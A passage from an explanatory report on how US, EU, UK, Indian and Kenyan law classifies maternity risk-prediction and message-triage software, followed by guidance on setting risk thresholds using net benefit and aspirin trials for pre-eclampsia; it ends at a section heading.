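| Sepsis or haemorrhage alarm | 3 and 4; also 1 and 2 if it uses hourly or continuous readings | Device under active oversight |
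| Software timing a caesarean from fetal heart signals | All four | Device under active oversight |
| Emergency flag on a patient's message, shown to nurses | Probably 3 and 4 | Probably a device under active oversight |
| The same flag, sent to the woman | 3 and probably 4 | Device; the single-output policy does not cover it |

The months-ahead score closely matches the FDA's cardiovascular example. Both use ordinary clinical information to estimate a risk that is not immediate, and both leave the professional time to think. The maker could try to take the software outside the device definition by replacing the score with a list of options, such as aspirin, home blood pressure checks and a repeat assessment later in pregnancy. But if the screen also showed the probability, the software would probably still need enforcement discretion, because the FDA has never said that a risk score can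 meet criterion 3. Removing the probability would make the legal position clearer, but the clinician and the woman would be worse off.

Adding software that reads the ultrasound image changes the legal result, even if the prediction and its purpose stay the same, because the FDA counts taking a measurement from an image as analysing it. Some pre-eclampsia models use the resistance to blood flow in the arteries of the womb, which a sonographer can measure with ultrasound. If the sonographer takes the measurement and enters the value, the scoring software receives a reported finding rather than an image. The FDA makes the same distinction in radiology, where software that summarises a radiologist's findings can benefit from enforcement discretion but software that generates those findings from the image cannot. A maker could therefore seek authorisation for the measuring function alone and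 keep the scoring function separate. The FDA has guidance on how it assesses products that combine the two.

The FDA lists an alarm for "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" as a device. It doesn't mention haemorrhage after birth, but this can also kill quickly, and an alarm for it is meant to make staff act at once. By contrast, a message telling a midwife that a woman at 14 weeks qualifies for aspirin and has no prescription is closer to the preventive care reminders that the FDA exempts. A tool used in an acute setting is not necessarily a device either. If staff calculate a haemorrhage risk score when a woman arrives in early labour, so that they can check the supply of blood, they might have several hours to review it. Whether that would exempt the score is uncertain, and the maker should ask the FDA before relying on this argument.

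In the FDA's caesarean example, the software analyses signals from electrical sensors on the woman's abdomen, a fetal heart rate monitor and a pressure catheter in the womb to determine when to intervene in a pregnancy at term. It fails criteria 1 and 2 because it analyses signals, and criteria 3 and 4 because it gives a specific directive for an urgent decision. Removing the urgency would not exempt it, because it would still analyse signals. Software that only sorted stored cardiotocograph traces into categories would also analyse a signal, so fetal-trace tools are likely to count as devices whatever their output.

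The flag on patients' messages is harder to classify. A written description of symptoms is medical information, so a text-only system meets criteria 1 and 2. A system that also analysed a photograph of a caesarean wound would not meet them, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. The label "emergency" is a specific output about an urgent decision, which suggests that the system fails criteria 3 and 4. The closest FDA example is a stroke triage tool that uses a radiologist's reported findings and admission details to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA classes the stroke tool as a device even though it analyses neither images nor signals.

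A maker could answer that a nurse needs less than a minute to read the original message and see why the system flagged it. With fixed rules like those in TRACE, the screen could show "reduced fetal movement, 34 weeks" beside the label. The FDA said in March 2026 that an alert may be exempt if the professional has enough time to consider its basis. But this argument is weaker for unflagged messages. If nurses deal with the apparent emergencies first, they may not open the other messages for hours, which is too late if the system has missed an emergency.

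The tool is easier to classify if it sends the flag directly to the woman. She is not a health care professional, so the software fails criterion 3 for a reason that the single-output policy does not excuse. The FDA proposed enforcement discretion for some low-risk patient and caregiver software in an earlier draft but left it out of the 2022 guidance (Arnold & Porter, 2022). The FDA did not restore it in the 2026 guidance, although other FDA policies may cover some simple functions. The software also fails criterion 3 if an unlicensed call handler at the hospital reads the flag instead of a nurse.

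### What the clinician must be able to review

A maker that relies on exemption or enforcement discretion has to show that a professional can review the basis of the output. The table below lists the information that the FDA recommends the software or its labelling provide. The right-hand column applies each recommendation to the invented 12-week tool.

| FDA recommendation | What the 12-week tool would provide |
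|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patient population | The estimate covers pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks, for use by trained midwives and doctors with adult women who are carrying one baby and not already taking aspirin |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them, their relevance and data quality | How to measure mean arterial pressure, which items of history to enter, and why each one matters |
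| General approach behind the recommendation | A plain description of the model and how it turns the inputs into a probability |
| Data behind the model | The hospitals, years and numbers of women, their ethnicity and other relevant characteristics, and whether the development and validation data were separate |
| Results of validation studies | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration, with any groups in which the results were poor or nobody tested the model |
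| Relevant information about this patient, including what is unknown | The values the software used, the ones that most affected her estimate, and any missing or unexpected data |

The labelling should also identify the sources used, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline. Makers can depart from this list if another approach allows independent review. The 2026 guidance also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and not overloading the reader. At a busy antenatal clinic, that could mean showing the woman's blood pressure and main risk factors beside the estimate, with the validation study one click away.

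A large training set is no substitute for these details. In one FDA example, a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The labelling names the purpose, user and population, and the decision is not urgent. The software is still a device because it does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent of each other, or which variables most influenced the result. A pre-eclampsia tool would also disclose too little if its maker described it only as "trained on 50,000 pregnancies at three hospitals".

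The maker may need usability testing to show that professionals can carry out the review. The FDA has no specific recommendations for that testing, though it may ask for results if it doubts that a tool meets criterion 4. A sensible test would give midwives some estimates based on a wrong blood pressure or a missing history, and count how many of these faults they notice.

The list covers what a maker discloses, not how well the tool performs. It sets no minimum sensitivity and does not require the tool to improve women's outcomes. A mediocre model with accurate labelling could meet criterion 4, and unless the FDA looked into the product, the clinician or hospital would be the first outside the company to judge whether it was good enough.

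### Is the looser policy a good idea?

The best legal argument for the looser policy is the statute's wording. Criterion 3 requires only that software support or provide recommendations to a professional. King & Spalding argued that in 2022 the FDA added conditions that are not in the law, including the exclusion of risk scores, and so claimed authority over software that Congress had removed from its control. The firm was not a neutral observer, since it encouraged companies to consider a court challenge and mentioned its own success in similar cases. Its reading is still plausible, because a risk of "about 1 in 20" supports a doctor's decision about whether to offer aspirin without dictating it.

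The FDA commissioner, Makary, said that the 2026 changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lighter regulation is reasonable up to a point for a 12-week score, because a false alarm usually leads to a conversation about aspirin. The 2022 policy also treated a simple guideline score more leniently than a new model using much the same information, even if the new model was more accurate. King & Spalding worried that the disclosures under criterion 4 would expose trade secrets, so some developers would choose the slower and more expensive FDA route to protect them. The 2026 text allows a more general summary of the method, a change that Gonzalez and Newberger welcome.

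The FDA made the change without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size. They agree that the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they warn that without proper validation, risk scores may endanger patients. They raise these concerns even though they are lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules and most of their readers stand to gain from lighter regulation.

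Their warning applies strongly to maternity care. Few studies of pregnancy models report external validation, and the externally validated pre-eclampsia models vary widely in sensitivity. Disclosure helps clinicians who have the time and training to interpret a validation study, but few midwives can appraise one during an appointment. Missed cases are particularly hard to catch this way, because the midwife has no obvious reason to question the estimate for a woman the tool did not flag.

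The statutory argument shows at most that Congress wanted less FDA control over this software, which is not evidence that a particular model works. The looser policy is defensible for scores that predict risk months ahead and lead to the offer of a low-risk treatment, such as aspirin, and it keeps the more dangerous tools (alarms, image readers and caesarean timers) under oversight. But hospitals take over part of the regulator's job for the scores that the policy exempts, and many may not realise this.

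The statute allows the health secretary to bring even a fully exempt type of software back under device regulation. The secretary must find that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and must first give notice and allow a period for comment. This protects women only after someone has noticed the danger, which requires records of what the tool predicted and what happened next.

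### Checking a maker's claim about the FDA

A maternity tool can be sold lawfully without FDA authorisation, either because it is exempt or because the FDA is exercising enforcement discretion. "FDA compliant" on a brochure may therefore mean only that the company has classified its own product. The hospital should ask for the company's reasoning in writing, criterion by criterion, and compare it with the screens that staff will use. If the reasoning describes a list of options for a doctor but the product sends a red alert to a call handler, the classification doesn't apply to the product the hospital is buying.

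If the maker says the FDA has authorised the tool, the hospital should ask for the authorisation number and the exact indications for use, then look them up in the FDA's public device databases. The indications should match the population, stage of pregnancy, user and outcome in the hospital's planned use. An authorisation to measure the fetus on an ultrasound image, for example, would not cover a pre-eclampsia prediction in the same package.

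A maker that is unsure how the criteria apply to its product can email the FDA's digital health staff, submit a formal request for a device determination (a 513(g) request), or ask for feedback through a Q-Submission. The guidance can be read either way for a two-week pre-eclampsia estimate or a message-sorting system, so a buyer of either can reasonably ask to see the FDA's reply before signing.

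## How European and British law classes the tool

An American maker may be able to sell the 12-week pre-eclampsia score without FDA authorisation, partly because a clinician can review the basis of its output. In the European Union, the same score would normally need an independent assessment before it could be sold. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that its maker intends for a medical purpose is a device even if a clinician reviews every result, and its class depends on the harm that a decision based on a wrong result could cause.

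### What counts as a medical purpose

The leading case, known as Snitem, concerned software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. A French decree made certification of this software compulsory from January 2015. Snitem, a trade association for device companies, challenged the decree together with Philips France. Some of the software already carried the CE mark, a maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Member states may not obstruct the sale of a device that carries the mark. The French court therefore needed to know whether prescribing software, which never acts on the patient's body, was a device.

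The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) held that the software was a medical device because it had a specifically medical purpose. It compared a patient's own data with the drugs her doctor was considering, in order to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The software qualified even though it worked only through the doctor, who still wrote the prescription. But use in a medical setting is not enough. Software that only stores, collects or transmits data is not a device, and if a product combines several modules, only those with a medical purpose need the CE mark.

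The Court applied a 1993 directive that the Medical Device Regulation has since replaced. The newer definition fits maternity risk scores better because it adds prediction and prognosis to the list of medical purposes. A maker that prints "predicts risk, does not diagnose" on the screen is therefore still describing a medical purpose.

Makers turn to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), usually cited as MDCG 2019-11, for the details. The European Commission chairs the group, which consists of representatives of the member states. Its guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission announced a revised version on 17 June 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). In *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*,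 Sobande (2025) found that the revision clarified the guidance, including on AI, but made no substantive changes.

The guidance sets out five steps, and the invented 12-week tool passes through them as follows:

1. It is software, because it turns input data into output data.
2. It is not an accessory to another device and does not control one, so it stands or falls on its own purpose.
3. It calculates a probability, which goes beyond storing, sending or looking up data.
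4. It does so for the benefit of an individual woman. A program that only counted pre-eclampsia cases across a region would leave the device rules at this point.
5. Its purpose, predicting a disease so that a clinician can offer prevention, is in the legal definition.

The likelihood of harm plays no part in these steps. It matters only afterwards, when the maker works out the class.

The software's inputs also affect which law applies. The coordination group places software that estimates the risk of Down's syndrome from blood markers and an ultrasound measurement under a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples taken from the body), because the blood results contribute most to the estimate. The 12-week tool uses only history, body measurements and blood pressure, so it stays under the Medical Device Regulation. If its maker added the placental proteins that some pre-eclampsia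 models use, the maker would have to judge which inputs contributed most. If the estimate depended mainly on the proteins, the tool would move to the in vitro diagnostics regulation, which has its own classes.

### Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions starts in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Separate provisions cover software that only monitors the body, and all other software is class I.

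Little software falls into class I in practice, because the coordination group reads "diagnostic or therapeutic decisions" broadly enough to include software that estimates the chance of developing a disease. The maker of ordinary class I software certifies its own product, but a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess software in class IIa or above.

Read literally, the rule would put a great deal of maternity software in class III, since almost any mistake about pre-eclampsia could conceivably end in a death. The coordination group narrows it by asking what harm is reasonably likely if the information is wrong. It also offers a table, for illustration only, that combines the patient's situation with the use of the information:

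| Situation or condition | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The group's examples show how much the columns affect the software's class. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is class III. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is class IIa, even though the group counts cancer as critical, because the ranking only informs the doctor's choice.

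The 12-week score supports the decision whether to offer aspirin, so it is at least class IIa. A false alarm does little harm, but a few of the women it misses might suffer severe harm that aspirin would have prevented. These women would still have routine blood pressure checks and could still qualify for aspirin based on their history, so a wrong estimate alone is unlikely to cause the harm.

Class IIa is therefore the better reading, although a notified body could argue for IIb on the grounds that pre-eclampsia is critical and the flag drives management. The argument for a higher class would be much stronger if the intended use allowed clinics to cancel blood pressure checks for unflagged women, because those checks are the main safeguard when the tool misses a case.

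**The message triage system.** A service that only delivers women's messages to nurses is not a device, even if the messages are medical, but a module that labels a message as an emergency is. The coordination group treats a laboratory module that uses patient data to reorder tests by urgency as medical device software, and a message sorter such as TRACE reorders patients in much the same way. TRACE's translation step is probably part of the device too, since the label depends on it.

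The label decides who gets attention first, so Rule 11 applies in full. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a wrong "not an emergency" could leave a woman who is bleeding or has severe pre-eclampsia waiting for hours. TRACE missed 19% of emergencies in its own test. Because the situation is critical and triage counts as driving clinical management under the international framework behind the table, the tool falls in class IIb. Class III is arguable if nurses see only the flagged messages, because nobody would then catch a missed emergency before it caused harm.

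The nurse's review affects the tool's classification only by making harm less likely. This can support a case for class IIb rather than class III, but the tool is still subject to the medical device rules.

Alarms that continuously monitor vital signs in intensive or emergency care are also class IIb. The coordination group puts devices that take readings at home for routine checks in class IIa.

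### What a hospital should look for

A CE mark alone does not show that anyone outside the company examined the tool. The hospital should ask for the tool's class, the notified body's certificate and the intended purpose it covers. The law defines intended purpose by the maker's sales material as well as the instructions, so a brochure claim that the tool will "detect pre-eclampsia early" can count against a maker that described a narrower purpose to its notified body. The maker also needs clinical evidence for every medical claim.

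Some older software may still be sold as class I. Under transitional rules, makers that certified their own software under the old directive can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions, including not significantly changing its design or purpose. A notified body may never have assessed a pre-eclampsia score sold under these rules. Hospitals that build a tool for their own patients can use a separate exemption for in-house devices, but they must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets the need and cannot pass the tool to another institution.

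### How the AI Act adds to the device rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require a third party to assess the product. Whether a tool is high-risk therefore depends largely on its device class under Rule 11. A 12-week score in class IIa needs assessment by a notified body, so it is high-risk under the AI Act, while a class I device would not be high-risk by this route.

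The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a risk-factor checklist. TRACE's triage rules are of that kind, but a language model supplies their input, so it would be hard to argue that a European version was not an AI system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, narrows what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or service efficiency, where these are unrelated to safety. A maker is unlikely to qualify for this exclusion by presenting message triage as a way to shorten the nurses' queue, because the amendments still treat a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. In any case, triage software sold by itself is the whole product, so its classification does not depend on whether it is a safety component.

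Article 6(2) provides a second route, which covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Point 5 includes emergency healthcare patient triage systems, as well as systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances. It applies regardless of the device's class. The most obvious example is software that orders the queue in an emergency department. The wording leaves some doubt about a messaging service that women use for every kind of question, but software that labels messages as emergencies so that nurses answer them first does the same job remotely, so its maker should assume that the entry applies.

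The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow preparatory task. A tool whose risk label can delay treatment is unlikely to qualify. A maker that claims the exception must still document its reasoning and register the system. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) notes that an attempt to remove this duty failed.

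If a triage system is both a medical device and listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the maker goes through one assessment under the device rules, and that assessment includes the Act's requirements.

### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 is addressed mainly to makers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with safeguards in proportion to the risk. The person overseeing it must be able to:

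- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a system that provides it is still classed as high-risk. The maker and the hospital can decide how the review works, but a confirm button that a midwife presses without seeing the inputs would do little to satisfy the article.

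Article 26 requires the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even a well-trained midwife lacks the authority to oversee the tool if she needs a consultant's permission to dismiss a flag.

The hospital must also ensure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the hospital must suspend it and tell the maker and the authorities. If an Annex III system helps to make decisions about people, the hospital must tell them that it is using the system. A public hospital must assess the effect of an Annex III triage system on fundamental rights before first use. The amendments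 let it refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating the material.

### When the duties start

The amendments postponed most of these duties. They were published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their official number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

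| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | The Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act's duty to support staff in learning about AI |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product rules such as those for devices |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product rules already give equal protection |
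| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III systems, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI systems that are high-risk through the device rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The original dates for the two high-risk groups were August 2026 and August 2027. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. The first reason is fair, since a maker cannot easily prove that it meets an unpublished standard. But the delay means that Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone who makes or uses these tools. Until they do, a hospital that wants a right to logs, training and an effective override would need to put it in the contract.

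The list of dates has no special rule for a triage system that is high-risk by both routes, so the safe course is to prepare for the earlier date, December 2027.

If a maker has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. This gives makers a reason to launch early and then leave the software alone, which is a bad incentive for a risk model because populations and clinical practice change and the model can need refitting to stay calibrated. The amendments do not specify whether refitting counts as a significant change. A buyer should ask the maker how it intends to handle updates, and a public hospital should plan for the 2030 date to apply to it.

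### The proposed revision of the device rules

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of the device regulations. It would rewrite Rule 11 to put some software in a lower class, and move medical devices to the part of the AI Act for products governed mainly by their own sector's rules. A risk score moved to class I would not need a notified body, so it would also no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1).

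The July 2026 amendments moved only machinery out of the full high-risk rules. Medical devices remain fully covered, as Freshfields points out. The argument for moving machinery was that two sets of safety rules duplicated each other, and device makers can make the same argument with some justification. The device rules already require risk management and clinical evidence. However, they cover automation bias and the hospital's duty to give reviewers authority in less detail, and both matter for a tool that midwives use under pressure.

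The revision has no legal force until the Parliament and Council adopt it, so a maker planning a launch should classify its product under the current Rule 11 and treat a lower class as a possible later saving.

### Great Britain

Great Britain still takes its device classes from the 1993 directive, through the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. They predate Rule 11 and suit hardware better than prediction software. An active device for direct diagnosis, or for monitoring vital functions, is usually class IIa or higher, but software that fits none of the specific rules is class I. The 12-week score does not diagnose, so its maker could probably certify the product itself and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A message triage system might also be class I, unless its label amounts to a direct diagnosis. The same score could need a notified body in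 the EU and in Northern Ireland, where EU device rules apply.

The UK government said in 2022 that it would align its software classes with the international framework behind the table above, which would move many class I products into a higher class. A maker should check with the MHRA whether the new classes have taken effect before relying on class I. Makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale since June 2025. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices for now, so a hospital there can choose a product that a notified body has already assessed. For a pre-eclampsia score, that assessment is better evidence than self-certification.

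The MHRA has been using AI Airlock, a scheme that began in 2024, to test how to regulate AI devices. The scheme lets makers try out ways of producing safety evidence under the agency's supervision. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. NHS standards in England require both the maker and the hospital to identify hazards and record how they control them, whatever the device class, and for class I software this record may be the most useful document the hospital has.

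### India and Kenya

TRACE runs in India, where the device rules have covered software since 2020. The Medical Devices Rules 2017 sort devices into classes A to D by risk, and the national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, oversees them. The definition of a device covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment. It doesn't name triage separately, so the maker would need to work out whether sorting messages serves one of the listed purposes. It would under the reasoning in Snitem, but that judgment has no force in India. A charity that runs its own system without selling it should also check whether it needs a licence.

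India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 allow AI to assist a doctor but not to counsel patients or prescribe to them. A system that sorts messages for staff fits these rules much more easily than one that writes the advice.

In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a large text-message service for mothers. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates medical devices there, and its guidelines use an international definition that includes software, again with four risk classes. The Data Protection Act 2019 applies whether or not the software is a device, and gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. If software marks a message as routine and nobody opens it until the next day, the woman who sent it could argue that the software alone made such a decision. A service can reduce that risk by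 having a person read the unflagged messages within a fixed time.

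## Setting the risk threshold before use

None of these laws fixes a risk threshold for a maternity tool. The maker can suggest one, but the hospital has to deal with the missed cases and false alarms that follow, so it needs its own reasons for the number. The work goes best in this order:

1. Name the action that a flag will trigger.
2. Judge how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.
3. Turn that judgement into a threshold.
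4. Check that staff can handle the flags it will produce.
5. Check that the predicted risks are right for local women, including separate groups of them.
6. Write the threshold down, and only then test the tool.

### One action for each threshold

A risk high enough to justify aspirin may be far too low to justify early delivery. If a flag can lead to either, the clinic needs to set a separate threshold for each action or decide which action the flag is for.

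The available action also changes during pregnancy. Aspirin prevents pre-eclampsia mainly when women start it by about 16 weeks, so the threshold used at 12 weeks does not suit the later round of screening that Nicolaides and his co-authors propose. The later threshold has to be based on what closer monitoring can achieve.

### From a judgement about harm to a percentage

Suppose a woman's predicted risk is p. Count the harm of a false alarm as 1 and the harm of a missed case as R, so that R is how many times worse the missed case is. Leaving her unflagged has an expected harm of p × R, because she turns out to be a case with probability p. Flagging her has an expected harm of 1 − p, the probability of a false alarm. Flagging does less harm whenever p × R is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + R). The threshold is therefore:

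risk threshold = 1 / (1 + R)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is 1/20, or 5%. Among 20 women who each have a 5% risk, on average one will be a case and 19 will not, so missing the one case would do as much harm as 19 false alarms. Above 5%, flagging is expected to do less harm than not flagging.

The values of R in this table are invented, to show how far the action can move the threshold.

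| What the flag triggers | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap tablet with few side effects | 99 | 1% |
| A half-hour appointment and extra monitoring | 19 | 5% |
| Admission to hospital | 4 | 20% |
| Delivery several weeks early | 1 | 50% |

Few clinicians have a value of R in mind, but most can answer a more concrete question: "How many women who would have stayed well would you put through this to reach one who would otherwise have become ill?" An answer of 19 gives the 5% threshold. The hospital should also ask women who use the service, since they bear both kinds of harm and their answers will probably vary more than the staff's.

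Counting the whole harm of the disease makes R too high, because a missed case adds only the harm that the action would have averted. Suppose a case of pre-eclampsia is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary course of aspirin, and aspirin prevents 62% of cases. Giving aspirin to a woman who would otherwise develop pre-eclampsia averts 62 units of harm on average, and the course itself causes one unit, so R is about 61 and the threshold is 1.6% instead of 1%. An action that averts no harm is not justified at any level of risk. Another mistake is to treat false alarms as harmless because the tablet is cheap, which leaves out the appointment, the worry and any side effects.

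Depression screening is a well-studied example of one score with several thresholds. The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale is a ten-question form that women complete during pregnancy or after birth. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) reports that different guides recommend flagging scores of 10 or more for "possible" depression and 13 or more for "probable" depression. If 10% of women have major depression, about 35% of those flagged at the lower cut-off have it, and about 60% of those flagged at the higher one.

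In pooled data from studies that checked the scale against clinical interviews, a cut-off of 10 flagged 85% of depressed women and 16% of the others. A cut-off of 13 flagged about two-thirds of depressed women and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 women, 100 of them depressed, lowering the cut-off from 13 to 10 therefore finds about 18 more cases and adds 99 false alarms. The lower cut-off is better if missing a depressed woman is more than about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. This condition seems easy to meet if a flag leads to a kind conversation with a health visitor, but harder if it uses a scarce psychiatrist appointment.

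The review *Screening for Perinatal Depression* makes the same distinction between broad screening, with cut-offs of 9 to 11, and narrow screening, with cut-offs of 12 or more. It cites a study of 594 women in which a cut-off of 12/13 missed 43% of the mothers who were depressed at four weeks and 53% of those depressed at eight weeks. A service that chose 13 to keep its waiting list short would need to know these miss rates.

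### Net benefit

The formula gives a threshold but does not show whether the tool is worth using at that threshold. Net benefit does. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, per woman screened, with each false positive weighted by the harm it does relative to the good of finding a case. For a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / women screened) − (false positives / women screened) × t / (1 − t)

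The weight t/(1 − t) equals 1/R. At a 5% threshold, then, each false alarm cancels one-nineteenth of a case found.

In the worked example of 10,000 women, the tool finds 225 of the 300 cases and raises 970 false alarms. At a 5% threshold, its net benefit is 0.0225 − 0.097/19, or about 0.017. Without the tool, the clinic could flag everyone, which would find all 300 cases but raise 9,700 false alarms, or flag nobody, which has a net benefit of zero by definition.

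| | 5% threshold (R = 19) | 1% threshold (R = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | 0.017 | 0.0215 |
| Flag everyone | −0.021 | 0.020 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.017 is equivalent to finding 17 cases per 1,000 women with no false alarms. At a 5% risk threshold, the tool is clearly the best of the three choices, and flagging everyone does more harm than good. At 1%, flagging everyone has almost the same net benefit as using the tool. The difference is equivalent to about 13 cases per 10,000 women, and it does not yet account for the time and tests needed to run the tool on all of them.

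For simplicity, the table uses a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90% in both columns. In practice, a clinic that lowered the threshold from 5% to 1% would flag more women. If the tool is well calibrated and its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier for the AUROC, then at 1% it would flag about 3,600 women, find 282 of the 300 cases and have a net benefit of about 0.025. The table therefore somewhat understates how well the tool would perform at 1%.

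As the action gets cheaper and safer, false alarms matter less, so R rises and the threshold falls. Once the threshold is below the risk among women the tool doesn't flag, the clinic would do better to drop the screening and offer the action to everyone. With the operating point fixed, the unflagged women have a risk of 75 in 8,805, or 0.85%. The threshold falls below that when a missed case is more than about 116 times as bad as a false alarm.

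That is a serious argument for offering aspirin to all pregnant women, and anyone who sets a threshold of 1% or lower has to answer it. The best reply is that it assumes aspirin helps low-risk women, and spares them harm, in the same proportions as high-risk women. Trials that enrol only women flagged as high-risk cannot establish this. Women with no particular reason to take a nightly tablet may also stop taking it, although a clinic could test this in a small trial.

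Researchers have begun to use net benefit to assess models for women who are already ill. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia* (Yang et al., 2025) applies it to two of the PIERS models. A hospital can ask any maker for the same analysis, usually drawn as a decision curve that shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. The hospital then reads the curve at its own threshold, because a good result at 30% doesn't show that a model is useful to a clinic that offers aspirin at 1%.

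### Aspirin at a risk of 1 in 100

The most thoroughly tested threshold in this field comes from ASPRE, a randomised trial of aspirin to prevent preterm pre-eclampsia (pre-eclampsia that leads to delivery before 37 weeks). The trial screened women with an algorithm from the Fetal Medicine Foundation, a research charity. The algorithm combines a woman's history with her blood pressure, blood flow in the arteries of the womb and placental proteins. Women with a risk of at least 1 in 100 counted as high risk. According to *Evidence-Based Prevention of Preeclampsia*, this threshold flagged 11% of women and found 77% of those who later had preterm pre-eclampsia.

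*Comparison of 75 mg versus 150 mg aspirin* reports that ASPRE screened 26,941 singleton pregnancies, and 1,776 high-risk women joined the randomised part. They took either 150 mg of aspirin or a placebo daily from 11–14 weeks until 36 weeks. The review *Preeclampsia* reports that 13 women (1.6%) in the aspirin group had preterm pre-eclampsia, compared with 35 (4.3%) in the placebo group (odds ratio 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.74). Four-fifths of the women took at least 85% of their tablets, and the groups did not differ significantly in other adverse events.

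In the trial, aspirin prevented about one case for every 37 women offered it. Women just above the cut-off benefit much less than this average. If aspirin reduces a 1% risk by the same proportion, about 160 women at that risk have to take it to prevent one case. A clinic that adopts a cut-off of 1 in 100 accepts that ratio, which is reasonable for a cheap drug that caused no detectable increase in harm in the trial.

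ASPRE provides strong evidence that aspirin works in women whom this algorithm flags. The evidence for the 1 in 100 cut-off is much weaker, because the trial did not compare it with 1 in 50 or 1 in 200 and did not randomise unflagged women.

The usual alternative is a checklist of risk factors. In 2013 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended aspirin only for women who had previously had early pre-eclampsia with delivery before 34 weeks, or pre-eclampsia in at least two pregnancies. It later widened this to women with any one high-risk factor, and told doctors to consider aspirin for those with several moderate ones. British, Canadian and Australasian guidance is roughly similar. *Evidence-Based Prevention of Preeclampsia* reports that screening on history and maternal characteristics alone detects 40% of preterm cases, about half the rate in ASPRE. This comparison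 is slightly unfair to checklists unless they also flag about 11% of women, because a broader list would find more cases but raise more false alarms. A checklist also leaves its risk threshold unstated, so nobody using the 2013 list could tell what risk was considered too low for aspirin.

A later trial in Asia, FORECAST, tested screening and aspirin together, again with a cut-off of 1 in 100. Hospitals switched, one group at a time, from ordinary care to screening. *Determinants of preterm pre‐eclampsia following low‐dose aspirin prophylaxis* reports that screening flagged 12.6% of 28,044 women and that 82.4% of those flagged took aspirin. Preterm pre-eclampsia affected 0.7% of women during the screening phase and 0.8% of the 10,440 women in the ordinary-care phase.

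If the detection rate and the effect of aspirin had matched ASPRE, preterm pre-eclampsia should have fallen by about two-fifths. The raw rates fell by about a tenth. These rates are not adjusted for changes over time or differences between hospitals, and some women in the ordinary-care phase may have taken aspirin anyway, so the true effect could be larger. Still, 84 of the 191 preterm cases in the screening phase were in women who were not flagged, or who were flagged but did not take aspirin. A good result among flagged women does not guarantee a large effect across all the clinic's patients, which is a reason to include women who decline aspirin when estimating how much harm a flag prevents.

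### Enough staff for the flags

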